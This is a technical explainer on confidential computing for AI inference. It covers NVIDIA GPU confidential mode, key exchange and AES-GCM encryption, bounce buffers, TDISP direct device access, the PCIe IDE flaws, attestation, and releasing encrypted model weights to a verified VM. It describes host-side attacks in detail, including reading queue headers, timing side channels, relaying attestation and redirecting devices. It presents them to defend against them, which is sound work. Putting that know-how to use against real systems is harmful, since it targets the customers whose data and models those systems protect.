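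Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware interface that engineers use to debug chips and that an attacker could use to look inside them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode closes every path by which the baseboard management controller could reach a customer's data, and leaves the controller only general information about the card's health.

Performance counters count events such as memory accesses or busy cycles so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. Their danger is less obvious because they contain no customer data, but the counts depend on the work the GPU is doing. An observer who can follow them might be able to tell when the GPU moves from one layer of a model to the next, and so estimate the number and size of the layers. Confidential mode therefore disables the counters.

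A GPU in confidential mode also restricts timing measurements. Asad and Grunseid found that on Blackwell B200 GPUs, CUDA's function for measuring the time between two events could return negative numbers. They describe this as a deliberate restriction on fine-grained timers, meant to prevent attacks that deduce secrets from how long an operation takes. The restriction is only partial, since they could still read the GPU's global timer from inside the VM and used it for their measurements. NVIDIA's profiler still started, but it turned off its tracing of GPU programs to prevent leaks of protected memory.

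Developers still need to profile their code, so NVIDIA offers a third mode, DevTools, in which the counters work. Its documents differ on what else the mode does. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption paths and bounce buffers remain in operation. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the protections are off, although the driver uses the same paths as in confidential mode. Neither account gives a reason to put secrets on a GPU in this mode. The signed report shows when a GPU is in DevTools mode, so a customer can refuse to use it.

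### One handshake and 44 keys

The GPU and the driver in the VM need keys that the host doesn't have, although the host carries every message between them. They agree on these keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up encrypted sessions. The driver opens the session and the GSP responds.

The exchange uses the Diffie-Hellman method. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g, which are public. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p. The host sees both messages but has no practical way to calculate this shared value from them.

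The key exchange alone does not prove who is at the other end. A host could impersonate the GPU to the driver and the driver to the GPU, and agree on a separate key with each. The driver therefore also needs the GPU's certificate and signed report as proof that it is talking to a genuine GPU.

The shared result is a master secret. Both sides use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, and Gu and colleagues identified 44 of them on the H100:

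| Processor in the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 2 | Commands from the driver, and replies |
| GSP | 2 | Small memory transfers between the driver and the GSP |
| GSP | 2 | Reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 4 | Work sent to SEC2 by the operating system's drivers and by applications |
| SEC2 | 2 | Commands to erase freed memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk copies |

Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, two for the drivers in the VM's operating system and two for applications. In each pair, one key is for data going to the GPU and the other is for data coming back. SEC2 has separate keys for encrypting and signing because the driver signs some commands without encrypting them.

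The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which hides the content of a message and also detects changes to it. Every message needs a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). The cipher combines the key K, the IV and a block counter i into a string of bits that looks random, and adds it to the plaintext bit by bit without carrying, an operation called exclusive-or (⊕):

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(K, IV, i)

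Here P is the plaintext and C the ciphertext. The receiver generates the same string and applies it again to recover the plaintext.

The encryption is secure only if no two messages under the same key use the same initialization vector (IV). Otherwise both messages are XORed with the same random-looking string, and anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels it out, because C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′. A host that knew one of the messages, such as part of a publicly available model, could then calculate the other. NVIDIA's software increases the IV with every message and can replace the key before the values run out. Channels on the same copy engine share keys but have separate IV counters, so the software must also keep their IVs from overlapping.

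AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the IV and the whole message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. If the host changes even one bit of a weight, the result is therefore an error instead of a subtly different model. The IV also protects against replay, in which the host records a valid message and delivers it again later. The receiver gets the IV from its own count instead of reading it from the message. When an old message arrives again, the count has increased, so the tag no longer matches.

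### A block of weights goes in and a token comes out

Suppose the clinic's model contains a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, which takes up 32 MiB at two bytes per weight. When the service starts, this matrix must move from the VM's private memory into the GPU.

1. **Private memory.** The VM has read the matrix from its disk and decrypted it. The processor's protection keeps the host out, and the memory modules hold only ciphertext.

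2. **The bounce buffer.** NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts a piece of the matrix with a copy engine's key for incoming data, and writes the ciphertext and its tag into the bounce buffer in shared memory. The host can read this buffer. It sees bytes that look random, and learns how many there are and when they arrived.

3. **The request.** The software tells a copy engine that a piece is ready. NVIDIA's account is that this command travels encrypted as well. The host can tell that something is happening but not which layer the weights belong to.

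4. **PCI Express.** The copy engine reads the bounce buffer by DMA, through the IOMMU. A probe on the link records the same ciphertext that the host already had. The host can change the IOMMU's table so that the GPU reads a different page, but the tag will not match and the transfer will fail.

5. **Protected GPU memory.** The copy engine decrypts the piece, checks the tag and stores the plaintext. The host sees nothing more of it, because the firewall blocks the window onto this memory.

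6. **Completion.** The GPU reports that the copy has finished, and the software reuses the buffer for the next piece. The GPU can encrypt and sign this signal too, but Gu and colleagues found that it doesn't do so on every path.

On a B200, Asad and Grunseid traced the decryption calls in the VM while 8.25 GiB of data came back from the GPU. They counted 17,505 calls averaging about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If the pieces sent to the GPU are the same size, the matrix needs about 65 of them and the whole 16 GB model about 31,000. AES-GCM encryption doesn't change the length of the data, so the host can add up the lengths of the ciphertexts and learn that the model is about 16 GB.

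NVIDIA's driver manages this bounce buffer itself. Linux has a general bounce buffer for any device that can't reach private memory, but Asad and Grunseid traced it and saw only disk and network traffic.

The letter's token numbers reach the GPU by the same route as the weights. The GPU then starts to generate the summary. Each new token is a number in protected memory, perhaps four bytes long. A copy engine encrypts it with a key for outgoing data and writes the ciphertext across PCI Express into the bounce buffer. Software in the VM checks the tag, decrypts the number in private memory and converts it to text. The VM then sends the text to the clinic under TLS.

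The host cannot read the token, but it can see that a very small message came back and how long after the previous one. If the service handles only this letter and fetches every token separately, a summary of 300 tokens causes about 300 such messages, so the host can estimate the summary's length. A busy service handles many requests together, and each fetch returns one token for every request, which makes a single summary harder to pick out. The Telekine paper criticises earlier proposals for GPU TEEs for leaking information in this way.

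Data takes the same route on Blackwell, at least in the systems tested so far. Blackwell's hardware can also give the GPU direct access to the VM's private memory and encrypt the PCI Express link, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as an alternative for servers with a suitable processor, firmware and driver. However, Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, report that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid found the same with version 595 in June 2026. Unlike Hopper, Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs.

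### What the host can still read and change

The link between the VM and the GPU carries more than weights and tokens. Gu and colleagues identified six communication paths, each with its own message format and rules for what to protect. NVIDIA built much of the software for these paths before confidential mode existed and had to adapt each path separately. Gu and colleagues found that the host could read some information on several of the paths.

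The driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues in shared memory, one for commands and one for replies. The content of each message is encrypted, but its header is not. The table of 129 addresses that the GPU uses to locate the parts of the queues is also unencrypted. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can find the table among many gigabytes of memory by searching for a location that contains its own address. Gu and colleagues found the table, followed it to the queues and read the headers from the hypervisor.

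The headers contain sequence numbers, message counts and pointers to the next message to read or write. From these, a host can tell when the driver calls the GSP and how far each call has progressed, but it doesn't see the commands themselves. Gu and colleagues could identify the commands in their own log only because they had recorded them inside the VM before encryption. They did so using a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit.

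They also warn that the host can alter the pointers and perhaps cause the GSP to skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't describe an attack that made the GPU do anything harmful. Encryption should limit the danger if the GSP counts its messages as the copy engines do, because a repeated or misplaced command would then fail its tag check. Skipping or delaying commands is easier, but the host can also stop the service by switching off the server, and confidential computing doesn't promise to prevent that.

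The GSP also moves small amounts of data between the driver and protected memory, because the driver can no longer use the window onto GPU memory for this. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 such transfers over the life of a VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar amounts of time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that times the messages might be able to tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers suggest that NVIDIA make every transfer take the same time or add random delays.

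When a GPU program uses an invalid address, or needs data that is in main memory, the GPU records a fault for the driver to handle. In confidential mode this record is in protected memory, where the driver can't read it, so the GSP encrypts the record and copies it to one of two buffers in shared memory. One buffer is for faults after which the GPU can retry the access, and the other is for faults where it can't. The host can't read the records, but it can still see, through BAR0, a pointer that moves with each new fault. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

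Gu and colleagues also found exposed control data on two of the paths that use SEC2. One is for unified memory, a feature that automatically moves data between main memory and GPU memory as programs need it. The driver uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of protected channels, then sends its work through them. The driver's queue to SEC2 is in unprotected shared memory, so a host could try to point SEC2 at commands the host wrote. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this attack may fail because the commands need a valid signature.

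The other path carries the commands to erase freed memory. The driver signs them but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can read which memory the driver is clearing and when. SEC2's completion signal has no protection, so a host could forge it and cause the driver to treat memory as clean when it still contains data. This would probably affect only one VM, because firmware erases memory between customers at reset and doesn't depend on this signal.

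The last path is CUDA, which carries the weights, prompts and outputs. Gu and colleagues could confirm less about this path than about the others, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant libraries closed. They saw the CUDA library fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They describe most of the rest of their account as reasoned speculation about what the design would need. They suppose that the copy engines handle weights and program code, and that SEC2 fetches and decrypts smaller items, such as each GPU program's launch settings.

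Other evidence supports the claim about bulk data. NVIDIA describes the same procedure, and Asad and Grunseid's trace shows 8.44 GiB decrypted for 8.25 GiB of data from the GPU, which rules out a large unencrypted transfer in that direction. For the smaller items, customers have only NVIDIA's statement that all communication between the processor and GPU memory is encrypted.

None of the findings lets the host read the clinic's letter or the model's weights. But they contradict Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, since the headers, pointers and completion signals are not. Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA encrypt this control data too. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither their paper nor their slides mention a reply. They tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so their results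 don't show whether NVIDIA has changed any of this in later versions.

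## Direct device access under the TDISP standard

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a device access a confidential VM's private memory once the VM has checked and accepted the device. A GPU can then read the clinic's letter directly from that memory and write the summary back. The VM no longer needs a bounce buffer or software encryption, because hardware at each end of the PCI Express link encrypts the traffic.

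PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express, introduced TDISP as an optional addition to the standard. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes almost two years of work that combined SR-IOV and the link encryption PCI Express already had. TDISP gives all manufacturers one procedure, so a VM could use largely the same code to accept a GPU, a network card or a storage controller. NVIDIA's bounce buffers, by contrast, depend on the company's own driver code and message formats.

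### Who takes part in an assignment

The host assigns the VM a TEE device interface (TDI), which is either a physical function, usually the whole device in the case of a GPU, or one of the virtual functions that SR-IOV creates. The change notes for the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025) describe two managers that negotiate the assignment. The device security manager is the part of the device that answers security requests, and it can serve many interfaces, such as all the virtual functions of one GPU. The TEE security manager is trusted firmware on the processor's side. Both the host and the VM send it requests, but the host can't change its code or read its keys.

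The two managers first open an SPDM session, in which the device proves its identity. In NVIDIA's current design, the driver inside the VM holds this session with the GPU. Under TDISP, the processor's firmware holds it, and the host only relays the messages through a mailbox in the device's configuration registers.

The managers then use the session to set up Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the PCI Express feature that encrypts the link. They install keys in the transmitter and receiver at each end, and the hardware uses these keys to encrypt every packet with AES-GCM and check its authentication tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that any switch between the processor and GPU must pass the encrypted packets through. An old switch can therefore prevent direct access even when the processor and GPU both support it.

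Linux leaves key installation to the firmware, although the host's own kernel could in principle do it more simply. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, explains that a confidential VM will later depend on that firmware to confirm that the device can be trusted, and that this confirmation would be unreliable if the host had chosen the keys.

IDE protects against the technician with a probe on the link (point 5 of the clinic example), but not against a hostile hypervisor, which runs at the processor's end, where the traffic is already decrypted. IDE covers the data path between two ports, while TDISP also covers the device's control interfaces, so that only an authorised TEE can operate them (Manocha, 2025).

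### From unlocked to running

Every TDI is in one of four states. Cadence, a company that sells chip-design tools, lists the messages that move it between them.

| State | What it means | How the device leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The default. The host can configure the device, and no secrets belong on it | A lock request |
| Locked | The configuration is fixed while the VM inspects it | A start request from the VM, a stop request, or a forbidden change |
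| Running | The device can read and write the VM's private memory | A stop request or a forbidden change |
| Error | The device has detected a forbidden change or a fault in the link's security, and withholds the VM's data | A stop request, which returns it to unlocked |

The host can use an unlocked device normally, for example to finish setting it up. To lock the device, the host sends the trusted firmware a request to bind it to one VM, with private mappings for its registers and private IOMMU entries for its DMA.

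Locking freezes the settings that the host could later use to undermine the assignment. The most important are the base address registers, which determine where the device's registers appear in the machine's address space, and the switches that allow the device to respond to accesses and issue DMA. The host controls the bus, so it can still send writes to these settings, but the device security manager detects them and puts the interface into the error state.

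The VM's own kernel must also respect the freeze. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, a set of AMD patches for Linux, includes a proposal to stop the kernel from needlessly touching the command register, which contains those switches. Without that change, an otherwise harmless routine in the VM could presumably put the VM's GPU into the error state.

While the interface is locked, the VM checks the device's certificate, which identifies its manufacturer, and signed measurements of the firmware it runs. The VM also checks the interface report, which lists the device's register ranges and how the device has configured them, so that it can compare the list with the mappings it has received. All of this information passes through the host. The Linux kernel developers treat that channel purely as transport, and the host's kernel does not interpret the messages.

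If the VM accepts the device's configuration, it sends a start request, which must contain the nonce, a random number that the device issued when it locked. The nonce limits the VM's approval to the configuration it inspected. If the host unlocks the device after the inspection, changes a setting and locks it again, the device issues a new nonce. The VM's start request still contains the old one, so the device rejects the request and does not start.

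In AMD's patches, software in the VM carries out these steps by writing to two files, "lock" and "accept", before loading the device's normal driver. For an accepted device, the patches remove the usual need for shared pages and a bounce buffer, and Kardashevskiy expects DMA to private memory to "work right away". The VM also creates private mappings for the register ranges listed in the interface report.

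### A hypervisor tries to redirect the GPU

Suppose the clinic's service runs on an Intel server with a GPU in the running state, and an attacker takes over the hypervisor. The GPU's registers appear at physical address A. The attacker wants to read the commands the driver writes there, and then the summary.

An attacker who controls the hypervisor could try to change the VM's mapping so that the driver writes to an ordinary page of host memory instead of to the device. This works immediately against a normal VM. Under Intel's design, however, the TDX module keeps the mapping in a page table that the hypervisor can't edit, according to the technical notes *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*. The attacker could supply a false mapping before the VM accepts the device, but it would not match the interface report.

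The attacker can leave the mapping alone and try to change the GPU's address instead. The hypervisor writes a new address into the GPU's base address register and places a device of its own at the old address, A, to receive the driver's next command. Because that register is frozen, the write puts the GPU into the error state. The substitute device doesn't have the IDE keys, so it can neither decrypt the driver's commands nor send an answer that passes the tag check.

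The remaining point from the clinic example is point 4, the IOMMU's table. With TDX Connect, the TDX module configures the IOMMU for private memory, checks that each region belongs to the right VM and clears old entries. The hypervisor's own table no longer governs transfers involving private memory.

The attacker can also try to use the hypervisor to read address A directly. Packets on an IDE link include a bit that marks traffic from a TEE, and the processor does not set this bit for the hypervisor's requests. The GPU rejects any request to access its protected registers if the bit is not set.

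In each case the attacker can stop the service but learns nothing from the letter. TDISP thus closes points 3 to 6 of the clinic example. Point 7, the GPU's own memory, still depends on protections inside the GPU, such as NVIDIA's firewall. TDISP requires such protections but leaves their design to the manufacturer. Direct access could also hide some of the control data that Gu and colleagues read from shared memory, if NVIDIA's driver moved those queues into private memory. An attacker could still see when the GPU is busy and how much traffic crosses the link.

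### Three flaws in the link encryption

In December 2025, PCI-SIG and several manufacturers disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification itself, which four Intel employees had found (The Hacker News, 2025). All three involve genuine, correctly encrypted packets that arrive at the wrong moment or in the wrong context. None of the flaws reveals an encryption key.

The Forbidden IDE Reordering flaw lets an attacker reorder packets without the receiver detecting it. For example, PCI Express normally guarantees that when a device writes a result to memory and then answers a status query, the result arrives first. If an attacker delays the result, software in the VM may receive confirmation that the GPU has finished and then read the buffer's old contents.

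Completion Timeout Redirection exploits the tags that match answers to requests. If a request times out, the sender may reuse its tag for a new request. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025), if the answer to the first request arrives after the second has gone out, the receiver takes it as the answer to the second. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that this can send data to the wrong security context.

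The third, Delayed Posted Redirection, arises when the host takes a device from one VM and assigns it to another. If nobody flushes the link or changes its keys properly, a write left over from the first assignment can take effect in the second. This is the most worrying of the three for a cloud company that rents the same GPU to a series of customers.

AMD rates each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, as does Intel's security advisory (2025), partly because the attack is complex and requires high privileges. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) also assumes physical or low-level access to the link. The flaws are almost irrelevant on an ordinary server, where an attacker with that much control has easier options. But confidential VMs are designed to withstand such an attacker, so the scores understate how much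 the flaws matter for them, although the complexity of the attacks is a real obstacle.

To fix the flaws, PCI-SIG has drafted a change to the specification that is due to be included in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply it to existing version 5 hardware. Users have to wait for firmware from their suppliers. For the third flaw, Intel also recommends moving to the first production release of TDX Connect. Cybersecurity Help marks a patch as available, but AMD's notice from the same week listed the processors that might be at risk without listing an update for them.

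The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. A Blackwell GPU's link to an affected processor may still be vulnerable, because the processor has a receiver too. Services that use bounce buffers don't depend on IDE, so the flaws don't weaken their current encryption.

### Intel's, AMD's and Arm's versions

TDISP defines how the device behaves and leaves it to each processor company to build the trusted firmware.

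| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA with device assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted firmware | TDX module | Firmware of AMD's secure processor | Realm Management Monitor |
| Where it runs | A protected mode of the main processor | A separate coprocessor on the chip | A protected mode of the main processor |
| Server processors | Xeon 6 with Performance-cores | EPYC 9005, judging by AMD's notice on the IDE flaws | Depends on the company that builds the chip |
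| In Linux 7.2 | Groundwork only | Link encryption | Basic framework shared with the others |

An SPDM handshake is slow because it involves public-key cryptography and several rounds of messages. AMD's coprocessor can run it without delaying the server's other work, but Intel's module shares the server's main cores, so a long operation there would hold up everything else. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a set of Intel patches for Linux, therefore adds support for module extensions whose operations the processor can interrupt and resume. *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)* instead describes a separate helper program that authenticates the device. Xu's patches are the better guide to the current design because they are Intel's own code.

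The three versions should look much the same from inside the VM. Developers from Intel, AMD, Arm and the RISC-V community built a common layer in Linux so that drivers and administrators do not have to handle each firmware differently. That layer accounts for much of the delay, because each company's code was held back until all of them had agreed on it.

### What works in 2026

Chips are ahead of the rest of the system in supporting direct device access. Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect in Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, but said customers could deploy it only once devices and the host's operating system and hypervisor also supported it. NVIDIA describes Blackwell as capable of direct access. In *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, a joint article from Intel and NVIDIA, Ferron-Jones and Middleton call both companies' hardware "architecturally prepared" for TDX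 Connect "as the ecosystem software matures".

The server that Asad and Grunseid tested in mid-2026 had a Xeon 6 processor and eight B200 GPUs, so both ends of the link had suitable hardware. It still used bounce buffers because, they write, direct access needs hardware and driver support that was not yet shipping on their system.

Firmware is one likely reason. Their server ran version 2.0.14 of the TDX module, and in December 2025 Intel expected the first production release of TDX Connect to come with version 2.1. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was also unfinished, at revision 0.91 in July 2025.

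Linux is the other missing piece. Kardashevskiy lists four phases for adding TDISP: link encryption, the lock-and-accept procedure, private register access and DMA, and finally checks on the device's certificates and measurements. By the summer of 2026 the main version of Linux had completed only the first, and only for AMD:

- **Linux 6.19** accepted the common layer and AMD's link encryption, as the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* records. The functions for TDISP itself were a skeleton. The developers' stated aim for this release, in a message published by the Linux news site LWN, was link encryption without confidential device assignment.
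- **Linux 7.0** brought larger buffers for attestation reports in this area. The summary that Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged mentions nothing about assigning devices.
- **Linux 7.1** was Xu's target for Intel's link encryption, which he himself called "quite aggressive". The code did not make it.
- **Linux 7.2** gained the ability to update the TDX module without restarting the server, which Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, presents as the biggest TDX change of the release.

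The kernel's change history supports this reading. Xu's patches build on a small component called "tdx_host". The Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/virt, branch v7.2-rc7* (2026) shows that this component was added only in 7.2, without the link encryption meant to follow it. The common layer's main file had not changed since November 2025, so AMD's lock-and-accept procedure had not been merged either. Arm's code was a work in progress in late 2025, according to another developers' message on LWN.

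A developer with an EPYC server and a suitable device can try direct access sooner by building a kernel from the unfinished host and guest code that AMD publishes. The result is not close to being a service to which a clinic should send letters. Checks on the device's certificate come in the last phase, and a VM that accepts a GPU without them lets whatever device the host has plugged in access its private memory.

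Linux's existing support has a narrower use, which Williams compares to memory encryption. On an AMD server with an IDE-capable device, the host can authenticate the device and may be able to use link encryption to defeat someone who inserts a recording device between it and the processor. This helps an operator guard against intruders in its data centre, but does not protect the customer from the operator.

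Cloud companies don't appear to offer direct access either. Ferron-Jones and Middleton name Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle as running confidential GPU services in production, all with bounce buffers, and their reference design uses the previous generation of Xeon processors. None of the vendors' documents mentions a cloud that offers direct access. Such a service could still exist despite the gaps in public Linux, because a large provider can run its own kernel and get firmware early.

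Claims about speed are still projections. Ferron-Jones and Middleton expect faster memory access and lower overhead from TDX Connect, but give no figures. Asad and Grunseid make a similar prediction and say it describes a direction rather than a measurement. They also expect TDISP to restore direct transfers between network cards and GPUs when both devices support the standard. Confidential mode currently blocks these transfers.

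Direct access would probably help the clinic's service only a little once the model is running. Little data then crosses the link, and a well-configured single B200 already loses less than 1 per cent of its throughput with bounce buffers. Direct access should help more when a service loads its weights or moves parts of the KV cache to main memory and back, because without it, gigabytes pass through encryption software on the processor.

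## Attestation and the release of weights and prompts

A customer cannot rely on the protections in a confidential VM and its GPU without a way to check that they are on. The clinic sees only the replies that the service sends over the internet, and these would look the same if a dishonest operator ran the model in an ordinary VM with the GPU's confidential mode off. The operator could also write a program that imitates a protected processor and reports the right settings. Attestation gives the clinic and the model's owner evidence that only genuine hardware can sign, and both can withhold their secrets until they have checked it.

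### What a quote contains

A measurement is a hash, a short number that the hardware or firmware calculates from a piece of software before running it. Changing one byte of the software changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to write a different program with the same hash. To record several components in one register, the processor combines each new hash with the register's existing value:

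R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so a malicious program that loads late in start-up cannot erase the record of its loading.

A quote is a set of measurements signed by the hardware. A chain of certificates, each certifying the key below it, links the signing key to a top certificate that belongs to the manufacturer (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA). The checker sends a nonce, or freshness value, with its request and expects to find it in the signed reply. Without the nonce, the host could record a good quote and present it again after changing the software. The checker also needs reference values, which are the measurements it is willing to accept. It can take them from the software's publisher or calculate them from its own copy of the software.

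The security company CENSUS examined Intel's version of this process on Google Cloud servers with H100 GPUs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) picks out these fields of a TDX quote as critical:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Measurement of the TDX module |
| MRTD | Measurement of the VM's initial contents, typically its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers that grow during start-up and afterwards |
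| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the VM chooses, such as a nonce or a hash |

To get a quote, the VM must first ask the processor for a report that only the same machine can verify. It then passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program outside the VM, which signs it with an attestation key. A certificate specific to that processor authenticates the key.

CENSUS built a VM from a standard Ubuntu image and tried to predict its measurements. It predicted RTMR1 exactly and reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google, although part of the firmware's source is closed. It did not calculate RTMR0 in advance, because events during start-up make that register harder to predict. A customer can therefore derive some reference values independently but has to trust Google about what the firmware does.

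CENSUS also points out that Intel could certify a different attestation key and the certificate chain would still be valid. It advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on a verification service's verdict. This helps against a service that approves the wrong software, but not against a dishonest Intel, because whoever controls the signing key can also choose which measurements to sign.

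### The GPU's own report

The processor's quote covers the VM but not the GPU, so an inference service needs a second report. To get it, software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this report is checked.

NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it derives a separate attestation key and signs that key's certificate with the identity key. The full chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate with its own, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

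The attestation report holds 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the GPU's firmware and driver versions. The verifier uses that block to fetch NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for those versions. It rejects the GPU if any record doesn't match its reference value. If all the records match, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

CENSUS found that the GPU's report doesn't show the ready state, so a remote customer can't tell from it whether the VM's software checked the GPU before using it. The customer has to rely on that software to make the check, and on the processor's quote as proof that the software is running.

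NVIDIA lets customers check the GPU's evidence with a local verifier, which runs inside the VM, or with its Remote Attestation Service, which runs on NVIDIA's servers. The local verifier normally still contacts NVIDIA for revocation data and reference values. Intel's Trust Authority service accepts evidence from both the processor and the GPU, but it checks only the processor's part itself and sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA. A customer can avoid Intel's service by checking the processor's quote against Intel's public certificates, but every customer has to trust NVIDIA, which also publishes the GPU's reference values.

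Attestation can also fail on genuine hardware. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation might fail because of a mismatched measurement record, and suggests fully stopping the VM while Google and NVIDIA work on a fix. Operators may be tempted to loosen the check after such failures, but a verifier that ignores unexpected records may also ignore altered firmware.

### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

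A valid quote from the processor shows that a particular VM is running on a genuine chip, and a valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. Even together, they don't show that the VM sends its data to that GPU.

The clinic's operator could connect a device it built to the VM and keep a genuine H100 in another server. When the VM sent its nonce, the device would forward it to the H100 and return the H100's signed report. The signature, nonce, certificates and measurements would all be correct. If the VM then agreed on encryption keys with the device, it would encrypt all 16 GB of weights, and later the clinic's letter, with keys the operator holds.

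The encrypted session can prevent this if the GPU proves its identity during the key exchange and the VM confirms that the same GPU signed the report. The operator's device cannot sign as the H100. If it relays the H100's side of the SPDM handshake unchanged, the VM shares its keys with the H100, and the device carries only ciphertext.

Published accounts disagree about the order of attestation and session setup. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. According to Gu and colleagues, the VM and the GPU set up the session before the GPU's main firmware starts, and attestation follows. The second account is more convincing because it is based on recordings of the driver's messages. The order makes little difference to the customer as long as the VM sends nothing secret until the GPU has passed attestation.

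A remote customer doesn't take part in that session and needs evidence that the GPU is tied to the VM. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to provide it. Software in the VM obtains the GPU's report, then places it with details of the machine in the user-data field of the processor's quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so the software would have to insert a hash of the report. The host then can't pair the quote with another GPU's report. However, the hash doesn't show where the software got the report, so the customer must still trust that the software got it from the GPU at the other end of its own session. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of the container manager Kubernetes, also bases trust on the processor. Its verifier checks the GPU's evidence together with the VM's measurement.

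Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for the results of such joint checks. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, say that a key owner should release secrets only when the verifier has established that all the components are trusted and bound together. But the field that records whether the components are "provably bound" is optional and can be "true", "false" or "unknown", so a verifier can follow the format without establishing that they are bound. A cautious key owner should insist on "true" and ask how the verifier determined it.

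A GPU can also answer attestation requests from outside the VM, which are used to check the operator's infrastructure. In their draft, Kostal and colleagues therefore include a field that states each report's purpose, so that a key owner can reject a report meant for something else. They also assume that the hardware stays fixed after the check. The operator must not be able to add a GPU to a running VM, because the attestation result describes only the components present when the verifier collected the evidence.

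Two attestation reports don't show where the machine is, even if they are securely bound together. An operator could run a genuine confidential VM in a private workshop, where someone with physical access may be able to extract attestation keys, while the customer believes it is in a guarded data centre. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the VM's attestation with evidence from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for, and check that both come from the same physical machine. They prove in a formal model that this defeats relay attacks, even with malicious software on the host, but the customer has to trust the cloud company about the machine's location. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, which accepts later requests from a VM only if they come from the same internet address.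 This makes it harder to move the VM, but an operator who controls the network can presumably move the address too.

### From encrypted weights to a loaded model

Suppose a developer licenses its 16 GB model to the clinic's provider but wants to prevent anyone there from copying it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for releasing the key that decrypts the model. With a confidential VM and a GPU, the full sequence is as follows.

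1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key held in a key-management service (KMS). The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.

2. **Start-up.** The host starts the VM from an image that contains no secrets. The processor and firmware measure the image, and the driver sets up its encrypted session with the GPU.

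3. **Evidence.** Software in the VM generates a temporary key pair and has the processor include the public key, or a hash of it, in the quote. It also collects the GPU's report.

4. **Request.** The VM sends the evidence and the wrapped data key to the KMS over TLS. The host carries this traffic but cannot read it.

5. **Decision.** The KMS checks the signatures, certificates, nonce and measurements against the developer's policy. It refuses the request if the VM is running in debug mode, which would let the host inspect it.

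6. **Release.** The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the VM's temporary public key and sends it back. Only the VM that produced the quote has the matching private key.

7. **Decryption.** The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory.

8. **Loading.** The driver encrypts the weights again with the session's keys and sends them through the bounce buffer to protected GPU memory.

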